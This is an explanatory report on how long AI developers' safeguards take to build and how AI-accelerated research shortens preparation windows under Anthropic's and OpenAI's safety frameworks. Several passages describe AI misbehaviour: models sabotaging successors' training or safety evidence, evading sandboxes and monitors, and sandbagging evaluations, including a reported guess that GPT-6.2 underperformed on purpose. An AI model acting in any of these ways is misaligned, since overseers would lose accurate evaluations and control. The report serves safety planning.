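# Preparing AI safeguards before the next danger level: lead time when AI speeds up AI research

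## What does it mean for safeguards to be ready in advance?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the largest, each publish a policy that describes levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the protections a model at each level needs. Those protections take time to build, so a developer that starts only once it has the dangerous model will have that model for a while without them. Readiness therefore depends largely on when the protections are finished and when the model reaches the dangerous level, and most of the terms below help distinguish such dates.

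### The if-then commitment

Policies of this sort build on a conditional promise. In its general form, from Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary to get Y working. Capability X is the *capability threshold*, or danger level.

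The primer's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the threshold when it can interactively advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The imagined attacker has a college education but no deep expertise, and can spend perhaps $50,000 and six months. Past this threshold, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

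The promise is appealing partly because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can all accept it. It requires strong protections next year if the dangerous capability arrives then, and little more than testing if the capability never arrives.

But the promise sets a deadline without a starting date. A company can work out when to start by forecasting when the threshold will be reached and counting backwards, and Carnegie Endowment lists this kind of planning among the benefits. Anthropic had already reported that its security and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next standard in time. This planning requires a decent forecast, though, and the primer acknowledges that dangerous capabilities may emerge rapidly while key protections take a long time to develop.

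Anthropic has since stepped back from the strict form. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company declines to promise the industry-wide measures alone.

### What the safeguards are

*Security safeguards* protect a model against theft, tampering or escape. They mainly need to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that it acquires in training and that encode its abilities. For example, a developer might have a rule that nobody can copy the weights without a hardware security key and a colleague's approval. Developers also have research secrets, which are harder to protect because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

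*Deployment safeguards* limit harmful use or behaviour of a model in service. The most familiar is probably a classifier, an automated filter that screens users' requests and the model's answers and blocks harmful ones, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. Classifiers are needed because users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

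A developer also needs protections for internal use, where employees may have less restricted versions of a model and AI agents write code and run experiments. For example, a rule might allow an AI agent to draft a change to the company's software but require a human engineer to approve it before it takes effect. Companies classify these internal protections differently. Anthropic (2024) counted employees' use under its deployment standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides safeguards by the source of the harm, with one set against malicious users and another against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own because its behaviour departs from what its developers intended.

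### Three scales

AI Safety Level (ASL) is Anthropic's name for a numbered set of safeguards, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. As Anthropic defined them in 2024, ASL-2 security would likely stop most opportunistic attackers, while ASL-3 guards against persistent misuse and against theft by groups without state backing. Anthropic now uses the numbers only for protections on existing models, because it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

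OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, and the level determines which safeguards it needs. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model makes possible a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Both levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

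Security levels SL1 to SL5 grade the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker a system can likely stop. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined SL1 as likely to stop amateurs, SL2 professional opportunists, SL3 crime syndicates and disloyal insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

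The numbers on one scale do not translate into numbers on another. Anthropic connects the scales by naming a RAND level where it needs one. For example, it thinks the industry would likely need security at roughly SL4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons.

### Four dates

For any threshold and any safeguard, four dates matter. Here they are for an invented developer that is building a filter against biological misuse.

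| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Work on the safeguard starts |
| 1 June | Tests detect that a new model has reached the threshold |
| 1 July | The developer's policy requires the safeguard (in this case, at release) |
| 1 October | The safeguard has passed its tests and works |

*Lead time* is the time from starting work on a safeguard to having it tested and working, which here is nine months. The *preparation window* is the time from starting work to the moment the policy requires the safeguard, here six months. The *shortfall* is whatever lead time exceeds the window by:

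shortfall = lead time − preparation window = 9 − 6 = 3 months

If the result is zero or less, the safeguard is ready in advance. If it is positive, the developer spends that long holding the model back, relying on a stopgap, or going ahead with weaker protection than it promised. If this developer had started three months earlier, on 1 October of the previous year, the nine months of work would have ended on 1 July and there would have been no shortfall. Starting a month earlier means finishing a month earlier, as long as the early start doesn't make the work take longer.

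Real dates are less clear-cut than those in the table, and detection is the hardest of the four to date. The ideal test for the weapons threshold would have novices try to build and release a weapon with the model's help. Nobody is going to run that test, so developers use easier substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work. A model may also do better later, with better prompting or tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model can therefore be above a threshold for some time before anyone knows.

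Developers allow for this with a *buffer*, a distance kept between current models and the threshold. They act when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. In 2024, Anthropic said it would act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic also said that year that the science of testing was too immature to give a precise figure for how wide the buffer should be.

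A policy's deadline for a safeguard depends on its *ready-by point*, the stage at which protections must be working. Depending on the framework, that may be further training, use inside the company, or public release. The choice matters a great deal for a developer that starts work only when it detects the threshold. The invented developer would still have had a month, from 1 June to 1 July, if the ready-by point were release. If it were further training, and the training run were still going, the developer would have had no time to prepare, and the shortfall would have equalled the entire lead time. The *start trigger* therefore matters too. It is the date, capability, forecast or measured speed of progress that obliges a developer to begin work.

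The last date can also mislead, because a safeguard that engineers have finished building may still not work. In 2024, Anthropic asked for evidence from red-teaming, in which skilled people attack the developer's own defences, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent dangerous help from a generally available system. It also asked for proof that it could find and fix new jailbreaks promptly, and for audits and independent expert testing of its security. Lead time includes all of this work, so a schedule that ends when the safeguard is built will understate it.

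### Why the order matters

For some safeguards, a delay of a few months may be tolerable. If a filter turns out to be weak, the developer can tighten it, or take the model offline while doing so, but cannot take back advice that a user has already received.

A developer cannot recall stolen weights. To use them, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running such a model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), whereas training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost $78 million. Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not help, because the filter stays on the developer's servers and the thief can undo the refusal training. Security improvements finished a month after the theft can protect the next model but not the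 stolen one.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These cases are good evidence that a leak is permanent, but they don't help much in estimating how much damage one would do, because the Carnegie Endowment judges that even the best models of 2024 probably fell short of the weapons threshold.

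The other reason is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it, so a safeguard due at release would come too late to prevent that harm. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by AI systems to lie mostly inside the major AI companies, where staff rely heavily on models and give them access to sensitive systems. A misaligned model there could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. OpenAI has a related cybersecurity concern, that a model able to work unaided for long stretches and evade its sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

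There are reasons not to build every conceivable protection as early as possible. Strong safeguards cost money and slow researchers down, and a team that prepares years ahead may prepare for the wrong threat. Anthropic's experience with fixed lists of controls supports this concern. The objection is weaker for security than for, say, a filter for one type of weapon. As Carnegie Endowment notes, many different threats call for well-protected weights, and that protection would plausibly help against dangers that nobody has yet identified.

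### The threshold that could move the others

One threshold in Anthropic's policy, AI research automation, could disrupt the separate timetables for all the others. It concerns AI systems that do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, for reasons that plausibly include automation, and was likely to accelerate further.

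The other thresholds in the policy concern chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned systems. Automated AI research has its own threshold because Anthropic worries that it could speed up AI progress until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". When the company first added a threshold of this kind in 2024, it wrote that such advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. OpenAI gives much the same reason for tracking AI self-improvement, saying that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its current oversight could identify and deal with them.

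For a developer in that position, the required dates for several safeguards would move earlier at the same time, possibly after work on them had begun, but the lead times would be no shorter.

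## How does faster progress shorten the preparation window?

The invented developer knew that its filter was due on 1 July. A real developer has to estimate that date from how far its models are from the threshold and how fast they are improving. If the models start to improve faster, the date moves closer, but the safeguard still takes just as long to build.

### From capability to months

The relation is simple enough to write down:

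preparation window = (capability distance ÷ rate of progress) − detection delay

The shortfall is still whatever lead time exceeds this window by.

Capability distance is how far the models are from the threshold when they reach the point where the developer plans to start work. If the developer plans to start when its models enter the buffer, this distance is the width of the buffer. Detection delay is the time the developer takes to notice that the models have entered the buffer. The formula assumes that the safeguard is due when a model crosses the threshold. If the safeguard is instead due at release, the developer also has the time between crossing and release.

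The distance to the next danger level and the rate of progress need to be measured in the same unit. One candidate is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In Anthropic's illustrative baseline year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress doubles in speed, two such years fit into one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

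An early version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, asked for a 6x buffer. Because growth of this kind multiplies, working out how long the buffer lasts takes logarithms:

time to cross the buffer = log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years, or about 9.8 months

At 81x a year, the same buffer lasts 4.9 months. For both rates, the table assumes a safeguard with a nine-month lead time, like the biological filter, and a developer that takes one month to notice how capable its models are.

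| | Progress at 9x a year | Progress at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cross a 6x buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Preparation window, after one month's detection delay | 8.8 months | 3.9 months |
| Shortfall for a nine-month safeguard | 0.2 months | 5.1 months |
| Buffer needed for nine months, with no detection delay | 5.2x | 27x |
| Buffer needed for nine months, with one month's delay | 6.2x | 39x |

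Because effective compute grows exponentially, doubling the rate of progress squares the buffer needed to cover the same nine months, from a factor of 5.2 to a factor of 27. At the baseline rate, the developer can start when its best model has about a fifth of the effective compute of the model that will need the safeguard. At the doubled rate, the developer has to start at one twenty-seventh, when it knows much less about what the later model will be able to do.

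These numbers, including the 9x, are illustrations rather than forecasts. Dangerous capability does not rise in fixed proportion to effective compute, so six times as much effective compute might take a model well past a threshold or leave it far short. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions there. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

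When progress doubles in speed, a month of testing still takes a month, so detection delay takes up a larger share of the available time and the window in the table shrinks by more than half. How much this matters depends on how a developer schedules its tests. In 2024, Anthropic set two limits on the gap between tests: a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The compute limit adjusts to the pace of progress, because a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months when effective compute grows 9x a year and 3.8 months when it grows 81x. At 81x a year, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, so a developer that relied on the six-month limit alone could enter and leave a 6x buffer between two tests. Anthropic had previously tested every three months, but found that this pushed teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve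 their methods.

### Forecasts, jumps and overlapping projects

A developer who forecasts the crossing and counts backwards to choose a start date can still need a large buffer, because progress may speed up after the forecast. Suppose the threshold is 27x away, which is 18 months at the baseline rate, and the safeguard takes nine months to build. The developer can reasonably plan to start at the end of month 9. Then, at the end of month 6, the rate of progress doubles. The models have covered a factor of 3 by then, and the remaining factor of 9 takes six months instead of twelve, so they reach the threshold at month 12. On the original plan, the safeguard is ready at month 18, six months late. Even if the developer notices the change and starts immediately, the safeguard is ready at month 15, three months late.

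Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability measures, compared with a single straight trend fitted to data from 2023 onward. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A developer that had extended the earlier trend would have expected its safeguard deadlines to arrive later than they did.

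Specialists have missed such changes too. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to the blogger thezvi's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A developer that planned around Greenblatt's figures would have expected a 12-month window to shrink to between 9 and 10.5 months, whereas at METR's central estimate it shrinks to about 6.

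The formula also assumes smooth progress, but a developer gains new capability in steps, one model at a time. If the next model has ten times the effective compute of the last, it can pass a 6x buffer in one step, so that no finished model ever falls inside the buffer. A developer that tests only finished models therefore needs a buffer that covers both the largest step it might take and the lead time. With a new model every six months at the baseline rate, each step is 3x, and the developer needs a buffer of about 16x (3 × 5.2) to be sure of nine months' notice.

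Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a possible real case, in which Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in 2026, appeared to bring more than eight months' progress in two months. On the illustrative baseline, a jump of that size would use up most of a 6x buffer. The estimate could be too high, because Anthropic may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. The model may also have been unusually large, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. That possibility matters less for preparation than for forecasting, because a model that crosses a threshold in a one-off jump still needs safeguards.

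Finally, faster progress shortens the time between successive thresholds. Suppose thresholds are a year apart at the baseline rate, and each safeguard takes nine months to prepare. A developer that starts on the next safeguard when its models reach one threshold will finish three months before they reach the next. If the gap shrinks to six months, the developer has to start each safeguard three months before its models reach the preceding threshold. If the gap shrinks to three months, it has to start each safeguard when its best model is still three thresholds short, and it will have three safeguards in preparation at any time.

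OpenAI expects its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement to require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and says it will need to have made significant progress on them by the time it reaches the lower High threshold. Such early work is difficult because the developer has to design protections for a model that nobody has tested.

### The speeds written into the thresholds

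Anthropic and OpenAI both define research automation partly by the speed of AI progress, so we can ask how much reaching their thresholds would shorten a preparation window.

Anthropic defines two alternative tests, the replacement of its research staff and the doubling of progress. In the first, a competitive cost means one within a factor of five. The second requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such contributions. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

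Progress in AI capabilities as a whole has to double. The February 2026 policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which some readers thought could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. The two can differ a good deal because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

In July 2026, Anthropic considered a harder case, in which chips become scarce and AI tools speed up research just enough to compensate. Progress would then be dramatically faster than without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue rather than accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better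 AI. It admits that turning this into a workable test has been difficult.

The revision is sensible for preparation, because the window depends on how fast models actually improve. But a speed-up shortens the window regardless of its cause. If progress doubled only because Anthropic had bought a huge number of chips, its windows would be half as long, even though the company would not have met this test. The threshold therefore gives poor warning of short windows in general, but it can indicate that windows which are already short may soon get shorter.

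Anthropic can meet the second test with either an observed or an expected doubling, and it has used the provision for expected doublings. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced in an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not believe its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

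Even a determination based on expectations may come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, nearly four months passed before Anthropic announced a crossing. At 81x a year, effective compute grows about fourfold in that time, which would use up most of a 6x buffer. Anthropic had warned investors in an earlier filing that it had not always recognised significant accelerations immediately and might miss future ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

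OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement involves much faster progress. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI gives two alternative indicators of this level. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

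A safeguard project that takes six months (26 weeks) would span 1.3 model generations at the 2024 pace, 2.6 at twice that pace, and 6.5 at OpenAI's Critical pace. At the Critical pace, a team that designed the safeguard around its newest model would deliver it when that model was six generations behind.

The lagging indicator also delays detection for a long time. If "several months" means three, about three generations would pass before OpenAI could call the pace sustained. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, a fivefold rate of progress would use up a 6x buffer in two months. At that rate, a developer that wanted nine months' notice would need a buffer of about 3,800x, and it is hard to see how it could usefully prepare for a model so far removed from the ones it has.

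Actual model releases already come faster than one every 20 weeks, although a release is not always a generation in OpenAI's sense. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Anthropic set a goal on 19 February of becoming better than outside testers at finding jailbreaks, and completed it on 6 October, ahead of its target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). If new models came out every two to three months, between two and four would arrive during a project of that length.

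### How far could automation compress progress?

The calculations so far take the speed of progress as given, but if AI does part of the research, that speed depends on how capable the AI is. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a developer hands a large share of its coding and experiments to a model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one.

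The rounds get shorter only if AI raises research productivity faster than improvements get harder to find. Suppose each new model doubles research productivity, and each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Each round then takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75 percent, as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next four take 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9 months. But if each improvement took 2.5 times as much research as the one before, each round would take 25 percent longer than the last, and progress would slow down even though AI was contributing more and more.

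In the accelerating case, the lengths never add up to more than 24 months, however many generations there are. After the first four, all the remaining generations together fit into 7.6 months, less than the nine months the filter takes. No company can produce infinitely many models in 7.6 months, so the pattern must break before then, but it could break too late to help a developer that still has nine months of safeguard work to do.

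Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the total time. If each generation took 95 percent as long as the last, instead of 75 percent, the total would be ten years, and the developer would have time to see the acceleration coming and move its start dates.

This sensitivity is the main reason for caution about dramatic extrapolations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. A measured doubling of speed is consistent with compounding acceleration, but also with a single increase to a faster, steady pace, in which case preparation windows would halve once and then stay the same length.

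Benjamin Todd has extrapolated the share of research that AI does, rather than the rate of progress. thezvi quotes his projection, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This would also be a problem for anyone planning a long safeguard project, but it does not directly give the length of the preparation window, because a company could automate nearly all of its research and still be limited by the speed of the rest.

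A developer can also slow the loop on purpose. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If each generation otherwise took four weeks, the wait would extend it to six, and a six-month project would span about four generations instead of six and a half.

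### Do compute and experiments set a limit?

The most serious reason to expect the loop to slow is that research also depends on experiments. Testing each new idea requires chips, and a large training run takes time no matter how quickly an AI system wrote the code for it. If AI speeds up only the other parts of the work, experiments will take up most of the schedule.

Suppose a generation takes 20 weeks: ten weeks of work that AI can speed up and ten weeks of experiments and training that it cannot. If AI does its part ten times faster, the generation takes 11 weeks. If AI does its part instantly, the generation still takes ten weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of two, however good the AI becomes. OpenAI's four-week generations would be possible only if the work that AI cannot speed up took no more than a fifth of the original time.

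Self-reports from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence for a bottleneck. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's estimate of the speed-up in benchmark scores was only 1.9 times. On the simple model above, that combination would mean that about half of the original time goes to work that AI doesn't speed up. But the polls may be wrong, since people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI. The two figures also cover different periods, since one describes the newest model and the other a year of progress.

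METR looked for bottlenecks more directly. In the passages that thezvi quotes, it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was also confident that the acceleration so far had not come from faster growth in training compute. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that chip supply determines the pace of progress, because Anthropic's pace appears to have risen without a matching change in the growth of training compute.

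METR's assessment does not settle the matter. METR is not confident in it, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can check very little of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The assessment also covers only twelve months, which is a short period for a claim about limits, though longer than the nine months in the worked example.

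A bottleneck can also shrink or grow. Researchers who choose their experiments better need fewer of them, and more efficient training gets more out of the same chips. If AI helps with both, the ten weeks that looked fixed may become eight or five. That time may instead grow if each further improvement takes larger experiments than the last.

If progress cannot exceed twice the old pace, four-week generations are ruled out and superintelligence within a year is much less likely. That limit would do little for the developer with the nine-month safeguard, who needs a 27x buffer at twice the old pace, compared with 5.2x at the old pace.

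## How quickly are danger levels being crossed now, and is AI research automation the cause?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made six announcements that their models had reached, or might have reached, a new danger level. Three came in the last eleven weeks of that period. This may not mean that danger levels are being crossed faster and faster, because the six announcements mix two companies and three kinds of danger, and only one involved a company moving from one level to the next in the same domain.

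### The record so far

The table shows when each company first declared a level. The last two cybersecurity and self-improvement entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

| Date | Company | Declaration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards switched on, mainly against chemical and biological weapons | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
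| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity (GPT-6 Astra) | Benchmarks and expert tests |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | AI research automation | Overall pace of progress and expected future models |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | High in AI self-improvement (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Tests on research tasks |

Some later models have no row in the table because they reached levels that OpenAI had already declared. OpenAI raised its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber from High to Critical in early November, according to BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?*. It also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity.

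The only completed interval between danger levels is OpenAI's in cybersecurity, which lasted 208 days, from High on 5 February to Critical on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

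Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. In expert-led trials, Astra also built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself.

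A developer that began a nine-month safeguard on the day of the High rating would have finished it about two months after models reached Critical. In biology, the same schedule would have left months to spare. When OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card, it had been treating its models as High in biology for 16 months and was only "beginning to prepare" for Critical (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

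Anthropic's record on biological risk looks similar. The company uses two danger levels: CB-1 is meaningful help for someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon, and CB-2 is the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, 16 months after the company had switched on ASL-3. The model still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from three weeks before, gave the same judgment "with some uncertainty".

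Averaging only the completed gaps therefore gives too short an estimate. The average includes the short gap, which has ended, but leaves out the two longer ones, which had already lasted more than twice as long by those dates and had not ended.

### Why the gaps are a poor clock

Even the seven-month figure depends on how much evidence OpenAI required before classifying a model. In February it treated a model as High because it could not rule that level out. In early August it could not rule out Critical for Astra either, but *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that it called this assessment preliminary and kept testing before classifying the model. If OpenAI had applied February's standard in August, the gap would have been about six months. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks over the summer, which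 may have delayed the classification further. But an earlier model may have reached High before February without anyone noticing, in which case the true gap was longer.

The companies also set the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some of the changes are improvements, but they mean that a model tested in September was held to a different standard from one tested in the spring.

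In its announcement about self-improvement, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at the High level that it was deploying externally. An internal model could have reached that level earlier, so 17 November may only be the release date.

Testers can also disagree about whether a model has improved. In thezvi's account of the GPT-6.2 card, scores on OpenAI's own biology tests fell slightly for the High level and rose slightly for Critical, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another evaluator, found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi's best guess is that the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, which ordinary noise might also explain. The guess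 is plausible, though, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

The record of level crossings also stops showing growth in capability once a model reaches the top level, Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts on an internal test of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, released eleven weeks earlier. Both models are at the Critical level. Capability can evidently grow further still, since no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular.

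### What the continuous measures show

A measure that changes with every model avoids some of these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can still track progress on harder tests when models max out the easier ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, a roughly steady rate that is faster than before. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 (150 points) and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (167), the rate was about 16 points a year, close to the trend.

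At 15 points a year, the best models gained about 8.5 points in the seven months between OpenAI's High and Critical ratings in cybersecurity, and about 20 points in the 16 months its biology rating stayed at High. So the levels aren't evenly spaced on a scale of general capability. A short gap can simply mean that two thresholds lie close together, so the seven months can be explained without any acceleration.

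The index could still fail to show an acceleration in the skills that matter most for a particular danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that results on its cybersecurity tasks were above their earlier trend. A developer preparing cyber safeguards should probably give these results more weight than the general index.

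METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of speed. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes with 50 percent success. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months, including the UK institute's estimate of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 percent success.

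METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that level in March. If horizons had continued to double every four months from 16 hours, they would have reached 64 hours by November. METR could not have distinguished that from 40 or 200 hours with these tasks, so the measure stopped being informative around the time people began to argue about acceleration.

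OpenAI has since published a measure without an obvious ceiling of this kind. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. The scores are given as log-perplexity, where lower is better. They cover *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, before a developer teaches the model to reason at length or follow instructions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models have gone below 0.8, and the scores fall much more steeply in 2026.

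This apparent acceleration may be compatible with Epoch's index, which does not show it. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more useful. Most of the gains in that period came from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The overall index would look steady if one source of progress took over as another slowed down.

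OpenAI measured the curve on its own internal code, which makes comparisons with other companies difficult. The researcher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Nobody knows how low a perfect model could score. As models approach that floor, small drops in the score may reflect large gains in ability, so a straight line may not mean steady progress.

The score is a poor guide to which abilities will appear when, and this is the bigger difficulty for anyone preparing safeguards. A developer could forecast the score perfectly and still not know which safeguard it would need. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before they began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, which happened once the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70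 but says he does not know what they will be.

### Is AI research automation the cause?

AI systems did more of the work of AI research in 2026. According to Anthropic's index of its own automation, the share of AI research that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still choose the priorities. Both claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its index.

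AI's share of the work differs from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

That calculation could be too low because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or too high if Claude leads many projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Either way, the rise from 1 to 26 percent does not amount to a 26-fold acceleration, or by itself even to a doubling.

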